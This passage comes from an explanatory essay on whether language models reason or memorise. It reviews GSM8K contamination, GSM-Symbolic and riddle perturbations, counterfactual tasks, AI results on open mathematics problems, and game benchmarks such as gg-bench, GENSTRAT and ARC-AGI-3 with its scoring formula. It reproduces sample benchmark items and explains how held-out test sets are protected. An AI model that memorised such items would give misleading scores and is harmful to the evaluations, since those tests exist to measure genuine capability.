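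Newer small models still show this drop. *Residual Context Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports drops of 2 to 7 points in the SDAR-Chat family, including one from 86.1% to 82.6%. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested four other small models for memorisation by checking whether they predicted a question better or worse after seeing others from the same set. Worse prediction is a sign of memorisation, because extra examples tend to disrupt the recall of memorised text. Depending on the model, between 21% and 78% of GSM8K questions showed this sign, but none did in a version with redefined arithmetic operators. The paper concludes that only memorisation can explain the difference. That conclusion is a little too strong, since a few examples of an unfamiliar notation would help almost any model predict the next one.

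For the strongest models, there was hardly any gap left to close after 2024, so GSM1k can't show how much they have improved since.

### Extra steps and irrelevant details

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. They also made some questions longer by adding clauses. In the original version of one, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs 6 + 25 = $31. One added clause lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, so the hour costs 6 + 7.50 + 10.50 = $24. A second added clause takes 25% off any bill over $10, which brings the total to $18.

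Their best-known change was to add a detail that sounds relevant but isn't. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, but five of them are a bit smaller than average. The total is

44 + 58 + 88 = 190

because a small kiwi is still a kiwi. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. The table shows the accuracy of seven of the 25 models.

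| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two clauses added | Irrelevant detail added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-tuned) | 87% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88% | 82.1% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| Llama 3 8B (instruction-tuned) | 74% | 74.6% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95% | 91.7% | 72.4% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
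| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were imitating steps from their training data rather than reasoning logically. The tests with new names and numbers are weak evidence for this. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. With just 100 original questions, a score of 87% has a margin of error of nearly 7 points either way, so chance alone could explain many of the drops. The new versions also contained somewhat larger numbers, and when Długosz and colleagues allowed for that, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the differences they found would not be significant under an earlier critic's assumptions, but they prefer their own.

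This criticism doesn't apply to the results on irrelevant details, which Długosz and colleagues didn't test. They also tested only fairly small models from the original list. The models in the table lost between 15 and 60 points when an irrelevant detail was added, far more than chance would explain. Most did no better even after seeing eight worked solutions to the same question with different numbers and no irrelevant detail.

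How people would do is less clear. Mirzadeh and colleagues say they wouldn't expect a change of names to confuse a schoolchild who understood the mathematics, but they didn't test any children. School problems rarely include a useless number, so some pupils might also look for a use for the five small kiwis. One of the supposedly irrelevant details is easy to mistake for a relevant one. The question is how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and the o1 models subtracted the donated items before comparing the costs. A mistake by o1-preview on another problem is harder to excuse. When asked what a shopper should pay now, given that prices were 10% lower last year, it reduced the bill from $291 to $261.90.

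All these scores come from models released by 2024, and they already suggest a trend toward smaller drops. The irrelevant detail lowered GPT-4o's score by about 32 points, but it lowered the score of o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, by about 15.

### Alice's brother

Models did even worse on a much shorter question. In *Alice in Wonderland*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2024) told models that Alice has N brothers and M sisters, then asked how many sisters her brother has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is his sister too. GPT-4o was right 65% of the time and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus 43%, but most models scored below 20%, and some never got it right.

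When GPT-4 was asked how many sisters Alice's brother has, its accuracy depended far more on the numbers than it should have. When Alice had one sister and four brothers, it nearly always gave the right answer, 2. When she had four sisters and one brother, it was nearly always wrong, usually answering 4 instead of 5. Nezhurina and colleagues describe the question as easy for people. People in a hurry may well forget to count Alice, but it would be strange if that depended on which of these two families they were asked about.

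The researchers used control questions that were much like more familiar versions of the problem. They asked how many siblings Alice has, how many brothers her sister has, and how many girls there are altogether. Most models answered these almost perfectly, even though the number of girls is also M + 1. The models therefore understood the family words and could add one, but they often failed to count Alice when asked how many sisters her brother has.

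The averages slightly understate the models' ability, because one of the three sets of instructions asked for only a number, with no working. But the results varied just as widely when the instructions said to think carefully. To address the objection that the brother could have half-sisters, Nezhurina and colleagues also wrote a version about friends that stated exactly who knew whom. The results again depended on the numbers in the problem.

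In one harder version of the problem, a solver has to work out how many cousins Alice's sister has from scattered facts about aunts and uncles. GPT-4o got fewer than 20% of these questions right, while o1-preview was nearly perfect. But o1-preview was less reliable on a puzzle about two overlapping circles of colleagues, scoring below 60% with some numbers in the puzzle and above 80% with others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also did better than most models on the cousin questions, but Anthropic released it after the first Alice questions were public, so its training data might have included them.

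*OpenThoughts* (2025) reran the version about friends on reasoning models trained on stronger models' worked solutions. Medium-sized ones scored far higher on average than the largest ordinary language models, but they were still unreliable, because their scores varied widely when the numbers in the problem changed.

### Familiar tasks with changed rules

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested language models on 11 kinds of task with the usual rules changed, which it called counterfactual tasks. For example, models had to add in unusual number bases, run programs in a version of Python that counts positions from 1 instead of 0, and judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped.

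In base 9, no digit can be larger than 8, so 27 + 62 makes 100, as in the earlier example. Adding 7 and 2 makes nine, so the last digit is 0 and 1 carries. Then 2 + 6 + 1 makes nine again, so the middle digit is also 0 and another 1 carries. Someone who ignores the base will write 89, which isn't a possible number in base 9.

GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM 2 all did much worse when the rules changed, and in arithmetic some scores fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. To check whether a model could interpret the new rule, the researchers also asked a simpler question, such as which number comes after 18 in base 9 (the answer is 20). GPT-4 usually answered these correctly, so it could generally interpret the new rule but couldn't apply it reliably.

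Familiarity with a base seems to have mattered more than its similarity to base 10. The models added better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap in arithmetic but didn't close it. Most scores under the new rules were still better than guessing, and models that did well under the usual rules tended to do well under the new ones. Wu and colleagues therefore concluded that the models were both reasoning and reciting, in proportions that varied with the task.

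The researchers didn't test people, but they supposed that people might also do worse at first and could adapt if they had enough time. That seems right for base 9, in which most adults would calculate slowly. A drop in people's scores would matter for interpreting the results, because the researchers admit that they couldn't always make the two versions equally hard. For example, numbers in base 9 tend to have more digits than in base 10, and base 11 needs an extra symbol.

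No one seems to have published a rerun of all 11 tasks on models from 2025 or 2026. It would be surprising if today's strongest models still had trouble with two-digit sums in base 9, given what they can do in mathematics, but this is only a prediction.

### Problems with no answer to copy

An altered school problem may still resemble something on the web. A problem that nobody has solved largely avoids this risk, because its answer isn't written down anywhere. Mathematics competitions come close to this, since the organisers set new problems each year and keep them secret until the competition.

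In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, it worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, with no internet or other tools, and three former medallists marked its proofs. It scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. Unlike GSM8K's problems, each of these requires a proof several pages long, and AI systems had done very badly at them until that year, according to Scientific American. The Decoder reports that critics complained OpenAI had said too little about the model's training data. The model may well have trained on decades of old olympiad problems, which students also use for practice.

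First Proof, a challenge from February 2026, used ten research problems that mathematicians had solved without publishing the answers (The Stack, *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research*). This is a good design for a held-out test because the answers exist but a model can't have read them. OpenAI (2026) judged that at least five of its model's ten attempts were probably correct. It had initially believed a sixth was correct too, but changed its assessment after experts reviewed it. The Stack also mentions that people prompted the model in ways that broke the rules, so the results may partly reflect human help.

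Problems listed as open may already have published solutions that a language model can copy. In October 2025, OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the main list of those problems, pointed out that the model had found solutions already published by other people, according to Mentat's *The redemption proof* (2026). Searching the literature can be useful, but open problems are meant to rule out this kind of copying.

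Seven months later, Bloom helped verify a real solution by an OpenAI model. In 1946 Erdős had asked how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and the model disproved the answer he expected. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* notes that it was a general-purpose reasoning model, not designed for mathematics or for this problem.

Soon afterward, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported that an early version of the company's next model, GPT-6 Astra, had solved ten problems on which there had been no progress for at least a decade. The model also wrote each proof in a form that the program Lean could check. OpenAI said that finding the solutions cost roughly $2,000, which Willison (2026) took to mean $2,000 each. Willison also noted that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had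 tried without success.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published when the model was released, reports two new results about prime numbers. Mathematicians had known for over a decade that there are infinitely many pairs of primes at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered that bound to 240. Astra helped lower it to 186. The model could build on earlier research, but it couldn't have copied the new bound, because nobody had proved it before.

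In October 2026, OpenAI partly answered Willison's question about failures. It posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, then withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*). Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) says in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of them.

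Progress on even 9% of open problems is strong evidence that a system does more than recombine patterns from its training data. Suppose a system that could only recombine patterns would make such progress on one open problem in 10,000 (an invented figure). A success is then 0.09/0.0001, or 900, times as likely from a system like OpenAI's as from one that only recombines. A failure hardly changes the odds, because both systems would usually fail, as would most mathematicians.

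These results refute the strong claim that language models "must fail on truly new problems". Many of the proofs probably only combine known methods in new ways, but so do most proofs by people. If combining known methods can settle a question that specialists had failed to answer for decades, then a model that works this way need not fail on new problems.

However, the results don't show that imitation alone is enough to solve unfamiliar word problems, because the models tested also had further training in reasoning. The claim that a pure imitator would fail at such problems may still be true, but it doesn't necessarily apply to today's strongest models.

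### The dispute over Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the most famous questions in mathematics, with a million-dollar prize, is whether a smooth flow under these equations can "blow up" by reaching infinite speed. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science (2026) reports in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours.

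The dispute is about where the method came from. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about their unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool in the previous two months, but the company says those prompts could not have influenced its model. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof for the case with no outside force, also with much help from AI.

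Neither side can easily prove its case. It is fairly easy to keep an answer secret until a test is over, as the First Proof mathematicians did. But the main idea of a method may fit in a sentence, and it could reach a model through its training data, through talk between colleagues, or through a prompt by someone who had heard that an approach looked promising. To rule this out, OpenAI would have to show an outsider its training data, its prompts and its staff's messages, and the outsider still couldn't check what people had said in person. For Buckmaster, a similar method is weak evidence that one group took it from the other, because two groups working on the same famous problem might choose the same approach independently.

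If a hint did reach OpenAI's agents, they deserve less credit for the idea. They would still have had to turn it into a complete proof, which is much more than most people could do with the same hint. There are hundreds of other examples of AI solving hard problems, so the dispute is more about who discovered the method than about whether AI can solve such problems.

### Easy questions that look like riddles

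A language model can get an easy question wrong because it resembles a different problem with a well-known answer. Open problems in mathematics are hard, but mathematicians usually state them precisely and don't write them to resemble other problems. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) removed the trick from each of 30 popular riddles. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, which needs no explanation because Monday is three days after Friday.

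Nine models answered both versions of every riddle ten times, and 100 people answered six questions each.

| | Real riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Models (average) | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

The models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, so this isn't only a problem with old systems. About nine out of ten of their mistakes on the altered riddles involved looking for a trick that wasn't there. Memorisation seems to be partly responsible. Given the first 40% of each original riddle, some models could complete many of them almost word for word. A model that had memorised a riddle was more likely to solve it, but less likely to solve the altered version.

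The excess drop, calculated as for invented operations and their familiar twins, is

(84.9 − 50.7) − (50.5 − 80.5) = 64.2 points

but this exaggerates the models' difficulty. Nearly half of it comes from the fact that people find real riddles hard, which says nothing about how models handle a new question. The difference on the altered riddles alone, about 30 points, is a fairer measure.

Even that comparison slightly favours people. A question that ends by asking how something is possible suggests a catch. The models saw each question on its own, while each person saw three real riddles and three altered ones in random order, so someone who had just seen a question with an obvious answer had reason to expect another. All the models also ran without their extended reasoning mode, which might have helped them notice that the question was easy.

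The models also differed widely. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly took most of the altered riddles literally and got 91% of all the questions right. Every other model treated more than a third of the altered riddles as trick questions.

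## Can language models play a game whose rules they have just been told?

A game leaves less room for dispute than an altered riddle, where people and language models could reasonably disagree about whether there was a catch. The game's rules settle what each player may do and who has won, so a tester can score the result without a judge. The tester can invent the rules just before the test and give people the same rulebook to get a human baseline. A tester can also change one rule of a familiar game so that good habits from the usual version lead to mistakes.

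### Noughts and crosses in reverse

Martin Gardner wrote about a reverse form of noughts and crosses in which the first player to get three in a row loses. Suppose it is O's turn in this position:

| X | X | |
|---|---|---|
| X | | O |
| O | | |

In the ordinary game, X is about to complete the top row, so O should block in the top right corner. The block also wins, because O then threatens to complete both the right-hand column and a diagonal, and X can stop only one.

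In the reverse game, the same move loses. X replies in the bottom middle, which leaves only the centre and the bottom right corner, and O completes a line by playing in either. O should have played in the bottom middle and left the top right corner for X, who loses by playing there. O can then force X to complete a line.

The block is a legal move, so a player can make this mistake without breaking any rules. Following new rules and working out what they imply are different skills, and a good test measures both.

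### From Metagame to the Gardner test

In 1992 the computer scientist Barney Pell proposed a contest called Metagame. Chess programs of the time got much of their strength from human analysis built into the software, so their wins partly reflected their programmers' understanding of chess. In Metagame, a generator would produce new chess-like games and each program would have to play them given only the rules, so programmers could prepare for the type of game but not for any particular one.

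Michael Genesereth of Stanford University developed a broader contest, General Game Playing, which began in 2005. As Scientific American describes it, programs on standard laptops play one another at games whose rules the organisers reveal only at the start. The organisers write the rules in a formal logical language. Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, give this example from noughts and crosses:

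```
(<= (column ?n ?x)
    (true (cell 1 ?n ?x))
    (true (cell 2 ?n ?x))
    (true (cell 3 ?n ?x)))
```

Under this rule, a symbol has filled a column if it is in rows 1, 2 and 3 of that column. Other rules determine who wins, so an organiser could reverse the game by changing only those.

Lehman and Miikkulainen (2015), in *General Video Game Playing as a Benchmark for Human-Competitive AI*, wanted to replace chat-based Turing tests, which they thought a program could do well on by "only faking intelligence". They also objected that General Game Playing gives a program an exact formal description of the game, which lets it simulate the consequences of its moves perfectly, as people generally can't. They proposed an unannounced set of video games in which the program would get only the picture and sound and would act through simulated controls. It would reach human level if its average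 ranking beat those of half the people who played the same games. The program would also have to discover the rules, which is a different problem from applying rules it has been told.

The Gardner test also states the rules, but in plain English. To pass, an AI must play well and never break a rule. The ban on illegal moves is strict, since people learning a board game often make one or two and nobody doubts their intelligence because of it. It is also easy for a simple program to satisfy by picking at random from a list of legal moves. The article suggests starting with Connect Four, Hex and Pentago, but people have written so much about these games that testers would need to change the rules to make them new to a language model.

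### How a general game player chooses a move

A program given a new game has no experience of it, but it can use the rules to simulate games against itself. The usual method is Monte Carlo tree search, which *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. In simplified form, it works as follows.

1. The program picks a move to explore from the current position.
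2. It continues through positions it has already examined until it reaches a new one.
3. It estimates the value of the new position, most simply by playing random legal moves to the end of the game.
4. It adds the result to its record for every move along the way.
5. It repeats these steps until its time runs out, then usually plays the move it explored most often.

A common way to choose which move to explore is to take the one with the highest value of

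average result + c √(ln N / n)

where *N* is the number of simulations so far, *n* is the number that tried this move, and *c* is a constant. The first term favours moves that have done well. The second favours moves the program has rarely tried, so that a little bad luck early on doesn't rule out a good one.

Random play is enough to find a winning move in the noughts-and-crosses position above. If both players choose at random after O's next move, O's chances of winning are as follows.

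| O's move | Ordinary game | Reverse game |
|---|---|---|
| Top right (the block) | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Centre | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Bottom middle | 1/6 | 5/6 |
| Bottom right | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The program works out each game from the rules and has no habit to overcome, so it blocks in the ordinary game and plays in the bottom middle in the reverse game.

A general game player is therefore a counterexample to the idea that success at new games shows general intelligence. It can play a game that nobody has ever played, so it isn't imitating anyone, but it adapts only to tasks that someone has translated into its formal language. It can't hold a conversation, solve a problem about Anna's apples or even read a rulebook in English.

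Search does not play every game well. Li and colleagues describe general game playing from rules alone as still challenging, partly because different games need different methods. A search method that excels when both players can see the whole board may play poker too predictably. Li's team had language models repeatedly rewrite the search procedure, keeping the versions that worked. Across more than 400 games, the resulting programs generally did better than most of 15 established versions of the method.

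The game designer Lantz argued in 2024 that no existing AI plays games. Lantz compares these programs to a card of blackjack instructions, which is a strategy that a player can use rather than a player itself. Lantz also points out that amateurs can repeatedly beat a superhuman Go program with one simple trick, because the program can't detect that it keeps losing and change its approach. A general game-playing program is less like the card, because it can use the rules of either blackjack or gin rummy, while the card covers only blackjack. Even if Lantz is right about the word "play", such a program still chooses good moves in games that are new to it.

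A language model can supply the ability to read English. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the written rules of a game and records of five random matches. The model wrote a program to simulate the game and corrected any errors that the researchers' software reported. Tree search then used the simulator to choose moves. The researchers tried this combination on ten games, four of which they had invented. In nine of the ten, including three of the invented ones, it did at least as well as the same model choosing its moves directly. The model never got the rules of gin rummy fully right, even after 500 calls. For most of the games, though, it understood the rules well enough to write them as code, so poor planning probably explains its weaker play without search.

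### Following the rules exactly

The formal language makes obedience easy to measure, because a simulator can calculate the right answer. Świechowski and colleagues gave four language models the rules of 35 games and asked them to work out positions and legal moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of them, got the next position exactly right 95.6% of the time. It listed all the legal moves correctly 83.9% of the time, but only 15% of the time in chess, where the list is long. When it had to work out the position after five moves from the start, it was right 73.4% of the time. Five independent steps at 95.6% would give

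0.956⁵ ≈ 0.80

so the accumulation of occasional errors could explain most of that drop.

Some of the mistakes came from following common sense instead of the rules. In a farming game, a player would expect buying or growing one commodity to mean losing any other kind, but the description left out the two rules requiring this. Gemini 2.5 Pro pointed out the omission when the researchers asked about it, but when simulating the game, it applied the missing rules without mentioning them. A person might do the same to be helpful, but it would count as a failure on the Gardner test.

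The model's accuracy also depended on the names used in the rules. When the researchers replaced the terms with unrelated dictionary words, accuracy after five moves fell from 73.4% to 52.3%. With random strings of letters and digits, it fell only to 64.3%. Since misleading words lowered accuracy more than meaningless strings, the model was probably relying partly on what the words usually mean. It still got most of the positions right with the random strings, which would be hard to do by recalling familiar games.

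Software can also force a model to obey the rules by offering it only legal moves, but the model can still play badly. Lucca (2026), in *Legal Is Not Good*, tested this with hexfolk, a strategy game written for the test in November 2026. Two small language models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, made invalid moves in 98% of their decisions when they could type anything. They made none when given a list of legal moves, but they still lost to a player that chose from the list at random. The larger model won 5 of its 50 games against that player, lost 37 and drew 8. The models often ended their turns with units unused and money unspent. Lucca tested no leading models, so the result doesn't show how well they would play.

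### Games written by a language model

Verma and colleagues published gg-bench in May 2025. They had OpenAI's o1 write rulebooks and code for 1,000 two-player games, then trained a program on each by self-play for a million steps. They removed games that crashed, never ended or needed too much computing power. They also compared versions of the program from different stages of training, and kept a game only if one version beat another more than 80% of the time. They used the losing version as the opponent, which gave them evidence that the opponent could be beaten. These filters left 126 games.

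Each language model received the rules, the current position and a list of legal moves, and played 30 matches of every game. Ordinary models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, won 7.4% to 9.5% of their matches. Models trained to reason at length won 31% to 36%. GPT-4o lost mostly because it was outplayed, and few of its losses were due to invalid moves.

These win rates are better than they look. The opponent was the weaker of two versions, but it had practised the game and ran 100 simulated matches before each move, whereas the language model had only just read the rules. A person in the model's position might lose most matches too, so without a human baseline the scores don't show how much of the difficulty came from the games being new. The gap between ordinary and reasoning models is more informative, because both faced the same opponents.

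One objection is that a language model may write games like those in its training data. Verma and colleagues checked this with software for detecting copied code. For a typical game, the closest match among the other games had a similarity score of 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.72 for a set of known plagiarised programs. But the check compared the games with one another, not with code on the web, and two programs can implement the same game in different code.

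Isolation, one of the researchers' own examples, shows the problem. Players take turns to claim squares on a line of 13, never next to a claimed square, and a player who can't move loses. The game is equivalent to Dawson's chess, which mathematicians already know. The first player can always win by taking the middle square and then mirroring the opponent's moves, a strategy that works in many games. When the researchers repeated the process with GPT-4o writing the games, only ten passed the checks, and eight of those were almost identical to noughts and crosses.

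Familiarity should make the games easier, so it can't explain the low scores. It might have inflated the higher ones, and o1 did score highest on the games it had written. But its lead over DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, was only about four points, within the margin of error.

### How people approach a new game

In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide a human baseline for 121 simpler games they created, in which players place pieces on a grid. The games differ in board size, the number of pieces that make a line and the number of moves in a turn. In some, a player who completes a line loses.

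In one experiment, 302 people played a selection of 40 of the games, playing each new game only once. The researchers compared their moves with those of several simple programs. A program that looks just one move ahead and favours moves that advance its own goal or hinder its opponent's matched people's choices best. A program that looks about five moves ahead matched them less well. First-time players therefore seem to rely on a form of search that takes very little computation. The one-move program matched people's play less well in the reverse games.

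Before anyone had played the games, 238 other participants estimated how likely each player was to win, and another 246 rated how much fun the games would be. The most popular game was played on a 5 × 5 board, and a player who got three in a row lost. In a companion study, *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked language models the same questions. The researchers could estimate the result under perfect play for 78 of the games.

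| | Match with perfect play (R²) | Games judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.62 | 69% |
| GPT-4, answering directly | 0.31 | 60% |
| o3 (OpenAI reasoning model) | 0.71 | 83% |
| GPT-5 | 0.82 | 88% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 0.89 | 91% |

An R² of 1 would mean the estimates followed the results of perfect play exactly. The scale runs from −1, a loss for the first player, to 1, a win, and an estimate counts as correct if it is within half a point of the true result.

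By 2025, reasoning models were better than first-time players at working out which player a new game favours. Published analysis of similar line-making games may have helped them, although most of the exact rules were new. GPT-5 was closer to perfect play than o3 but further from the human estimates, so it would have scored lower than o3 on a test that rewarded resemblance to people.

Fun has no correct answer, so the researchers could only measure how closely the models' judgments of it matched people's. Models that reasoned before answering generally matched people more closely than models that didn't, but newer models weren't consistently closer than older ones. The people also disagreed with one another more about fun than about fairness.

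### Results from 2026

By 2026, understanding stated rules was no longer much of an obstacle for a strong model in short text games. In *DiG-bench*, Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on 70 new games handmade by experts. The model won 69 when given a short description of the rules and the goal, compared with 18 when it wasn't. The description contained no advice on strategy. The games are series of puzzles, so they don't test whether a model can outthink an opponent.

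*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two-player card games. Its generator assembles each game at random from parts such as betting rounds, auctions and chances to peek at a card, then writes a rulebook in English. The games therefore don't depend on what a language model can invent, although anyone who knows poker will recognise many of the parts. In one game, each player starts with 10 chips and three cards from an eight-card deck. Between two rounds of betting, a player may look at one of the opponent's cards, with a 50% chance of having to pay a chip. At the end, a pair of jacks adds three points to a hand and each king subtracts three.

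Twelve models played more than 40,000 matches across 50 of these games. As in gg-bench, they chose from a list of legal moves. For 27 games, the researchers calculated a perfect strategy that no opponent can beat on average when the players swap seats. Against it, the five leading models they tested almost broke even, losing an average of 0.004 chips per deal, while the three weakest lost 0.88. GPT-6 Astra was the most accurate, with 99.1% of its scored decisions as good as any available move.

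A model can break even against a perfect strategy without playing perfectly, because that strategy doesn't exploit an opponent's habits. In games with hidden cards, a player should sometimes vary its moves at random to avoid giving information away. The models rarely did, but the researchers estimated that an opponent who fully exploited this would gain only about 0.06 chips per deal against the best models.

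No people took part, so the results don't show how a first-time human player would compare. The leading models' success is still clear without that comparison, because perfect play is a demanding standard. The main gap in the evidence is for the 16 hardest games, since only 2 of them were small enough for the researchers to score decisions against perfect play.

After the tournament, some rulebooks turned out to be missing details, and 12 misstated when a player had to pay a hidden cost. Correcting the errors and rerunning matches moved no model by more than one place in the ranking. The ranking was also similar on six new games from the same software, including a board game, a market and a negotiation. The models' skill therefore extends beyond betting games, at least to other short games with a clear rulebook.

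## Can language models work out the rules of an unexplained game?

Without a rulebook, a player has to discover what the controls do, what the objects are and what counts as winning. This can make a game much harder. Gemini 3.1 Pro won about a quarter as many DiG-bench games without a description of the rules and goal as it did with one.

Suppose a player of an unfamiliar game walks into a wall, and a coloured bar at the edge of the screen gets shorter. The bar might track moves or collisions. If both ideas seemed equally likely beforehand, they still do, because both predict what happened. Walking into the wall again would teach the player nothing. The player can find out which idea is right by stepping into open space, which would shorten the bar only if it tracks moves.

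An observation is evidence for one idea about a game's rules over another only if the two ideas gave it different probabilities. An efficient player therefore tries actions for which the plausible ideas predict different results. A player who has read the rules can skip this exploration and start planning.

### The case for hiding the rules

Ying and colleagues argue that this kind of learning is central to human intelligence and that most tests of AI don't measure it. They use the term "world model" for a player's internal picture of a game, including its objects, rules and causes. People can build one quickly because they start with general ideas, such as that solid things block one another, and fill in the details by trying things out. Hiding the rules makes building a world model part of the test.

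Ying and colleagues count a game as new only if the player has to build a new world model or substantially revise an old one. The tester might hide what the objects do, what the actions do or what the goal is, and later levels might change any of these. A rule could also change during play and make the player's goal impossible, so that the player has to notice and choose another. Well-known games don't qualify, partly because anyone can look up a walkthrough.

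The requirement that ordinary people can learn them slightly limits how novel the games can be, because a game that people find intuitive must draw on ideas they already have, and people have written about most of those ideas.

Winning is only an indirect sign that a player has found the rules. Ying and colleagues suggest also measuring how many levels a player passes for a given amount of experience, examining how it explores, and asking it about the game. In AutumnBench, one of their examples, the player first explores a small grid world without a goal. It must then show what it has learned, for instance by identifying which event breaks the rules. In one world, adding a grey block makes a balloon sink, and a player that has discovered this can spot a picture in which the balloon is in the wrong place.

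They accept that a system might adapt without any world model, by reacting well to what it sees. A small contest in the summer of 2025 gave a modest example. The winning program, from Tufa Labs, used a neural network to predict which actions would change the screen, then tried those. It completed 18 levels of three hidden games and scored 12.58%. The runner-up kept a map of the screens it had seen. Both programs explored as widely as they could to find a winning combination. This suggests that a test of hidden rules should count how many actions a player needs.

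### How ARC-AGI-3 works

The contest was a preview of ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026. Chollet, who created the ARC tests, is one of Ying's co-authors, so the argument for hidden-rule games and the best-known test of this kind are not independent. According to the technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a game works as follows.

1. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. Sometimes a short series of grids shows something moving.
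2. The player chooses an action. Each game allows some of the following: five keys, an undo button and clicking on a cell.
3. The game shows the result. Nothing changes while the player is thinking, so quick reactions don't help.
4. When the player meets the winning condition, which nobody has explained, the next level begins.

In one game, the player can slide rows of tiles sideways. The only clue to the goal is a single yellow cell at the bottom of the screen, which means that the yellow cells in the tiles have to line up.

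The first level of each game is deliberately easy and works as a tutorial. The designers made later levels add new mechanics and combine them with earlier ones, rather than just get bigger. A player who passed a level by luck will therefore probably get stuck soon afterwards.

The designers also tried to keep out anything a player could know from elsewhere. The games contain no letters, numbers or pictures of familiar things such as keys, and green doesn't mean "go". The designers keep the games' names secret, because a name might give away the goal, and publicly identify each game by a four-character code. To check that two games differed enough, they looked for a single program that could solve both. If it was less than about half as long as two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar. They also ran random players to check that luck was rarely enough to win. The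 target was at most one success in 10,000 tries, although in the opening level of the game ls20 a random player wins once in 355.

ARC Prize has published 25 of the 135 games as a demonstration, uses 55 to test commercial models through their companies' servers, and keeps the other 55 for its competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and have mostly different mechanics. ARC Prize designed them this way because the hidden and public tasks in ARC-AGI-2 were very similar.

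### Scoring a level

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* defines the measure, Relative Human Action Efficiency. For each level that the AI completes,

level score = (human baseline actions / AI actions)²

If the human baseline is 10 actions and the AI takes 20, the score is (10/20)², or 25%. Without the square it would be 50%, which the designers thought too generous. Only actions that affect the game count, so thinking longer doesn't lower the score. An AI that beats the baseline can score up to 115% on a level, and this can make up for a lower score on another level.

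The game score is a weighted average of the level scores. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2 and so on, so later levels count for more. The example below uses invented numbers for a game with six levels.

| Level | Weight | Human baseline | AI's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 40 | 25% |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 30 | 100% |
| 4 to 6 | 15 in total | – | not completed | 0% |

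The game score is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 1) / 21 ≈ 21%

Even if the AI had been perfectly efficient on level 2, it would have scored only 6/21, or 29%, for finishing half the levels. The overall score is the average across all the games.

A low score can therefore mean that an AI finished few levels or that it finished many slowly. In official runs, ARC Prize stops a model that has used five times the baseline on a level, so even a slowly completed level is worth at least (1/5)², or 4%. The score also doesn't show how a player found the solution. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) points out that a model and a person who play in similar ways may still have formed different ideas about the game.

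### The people behind the baseline

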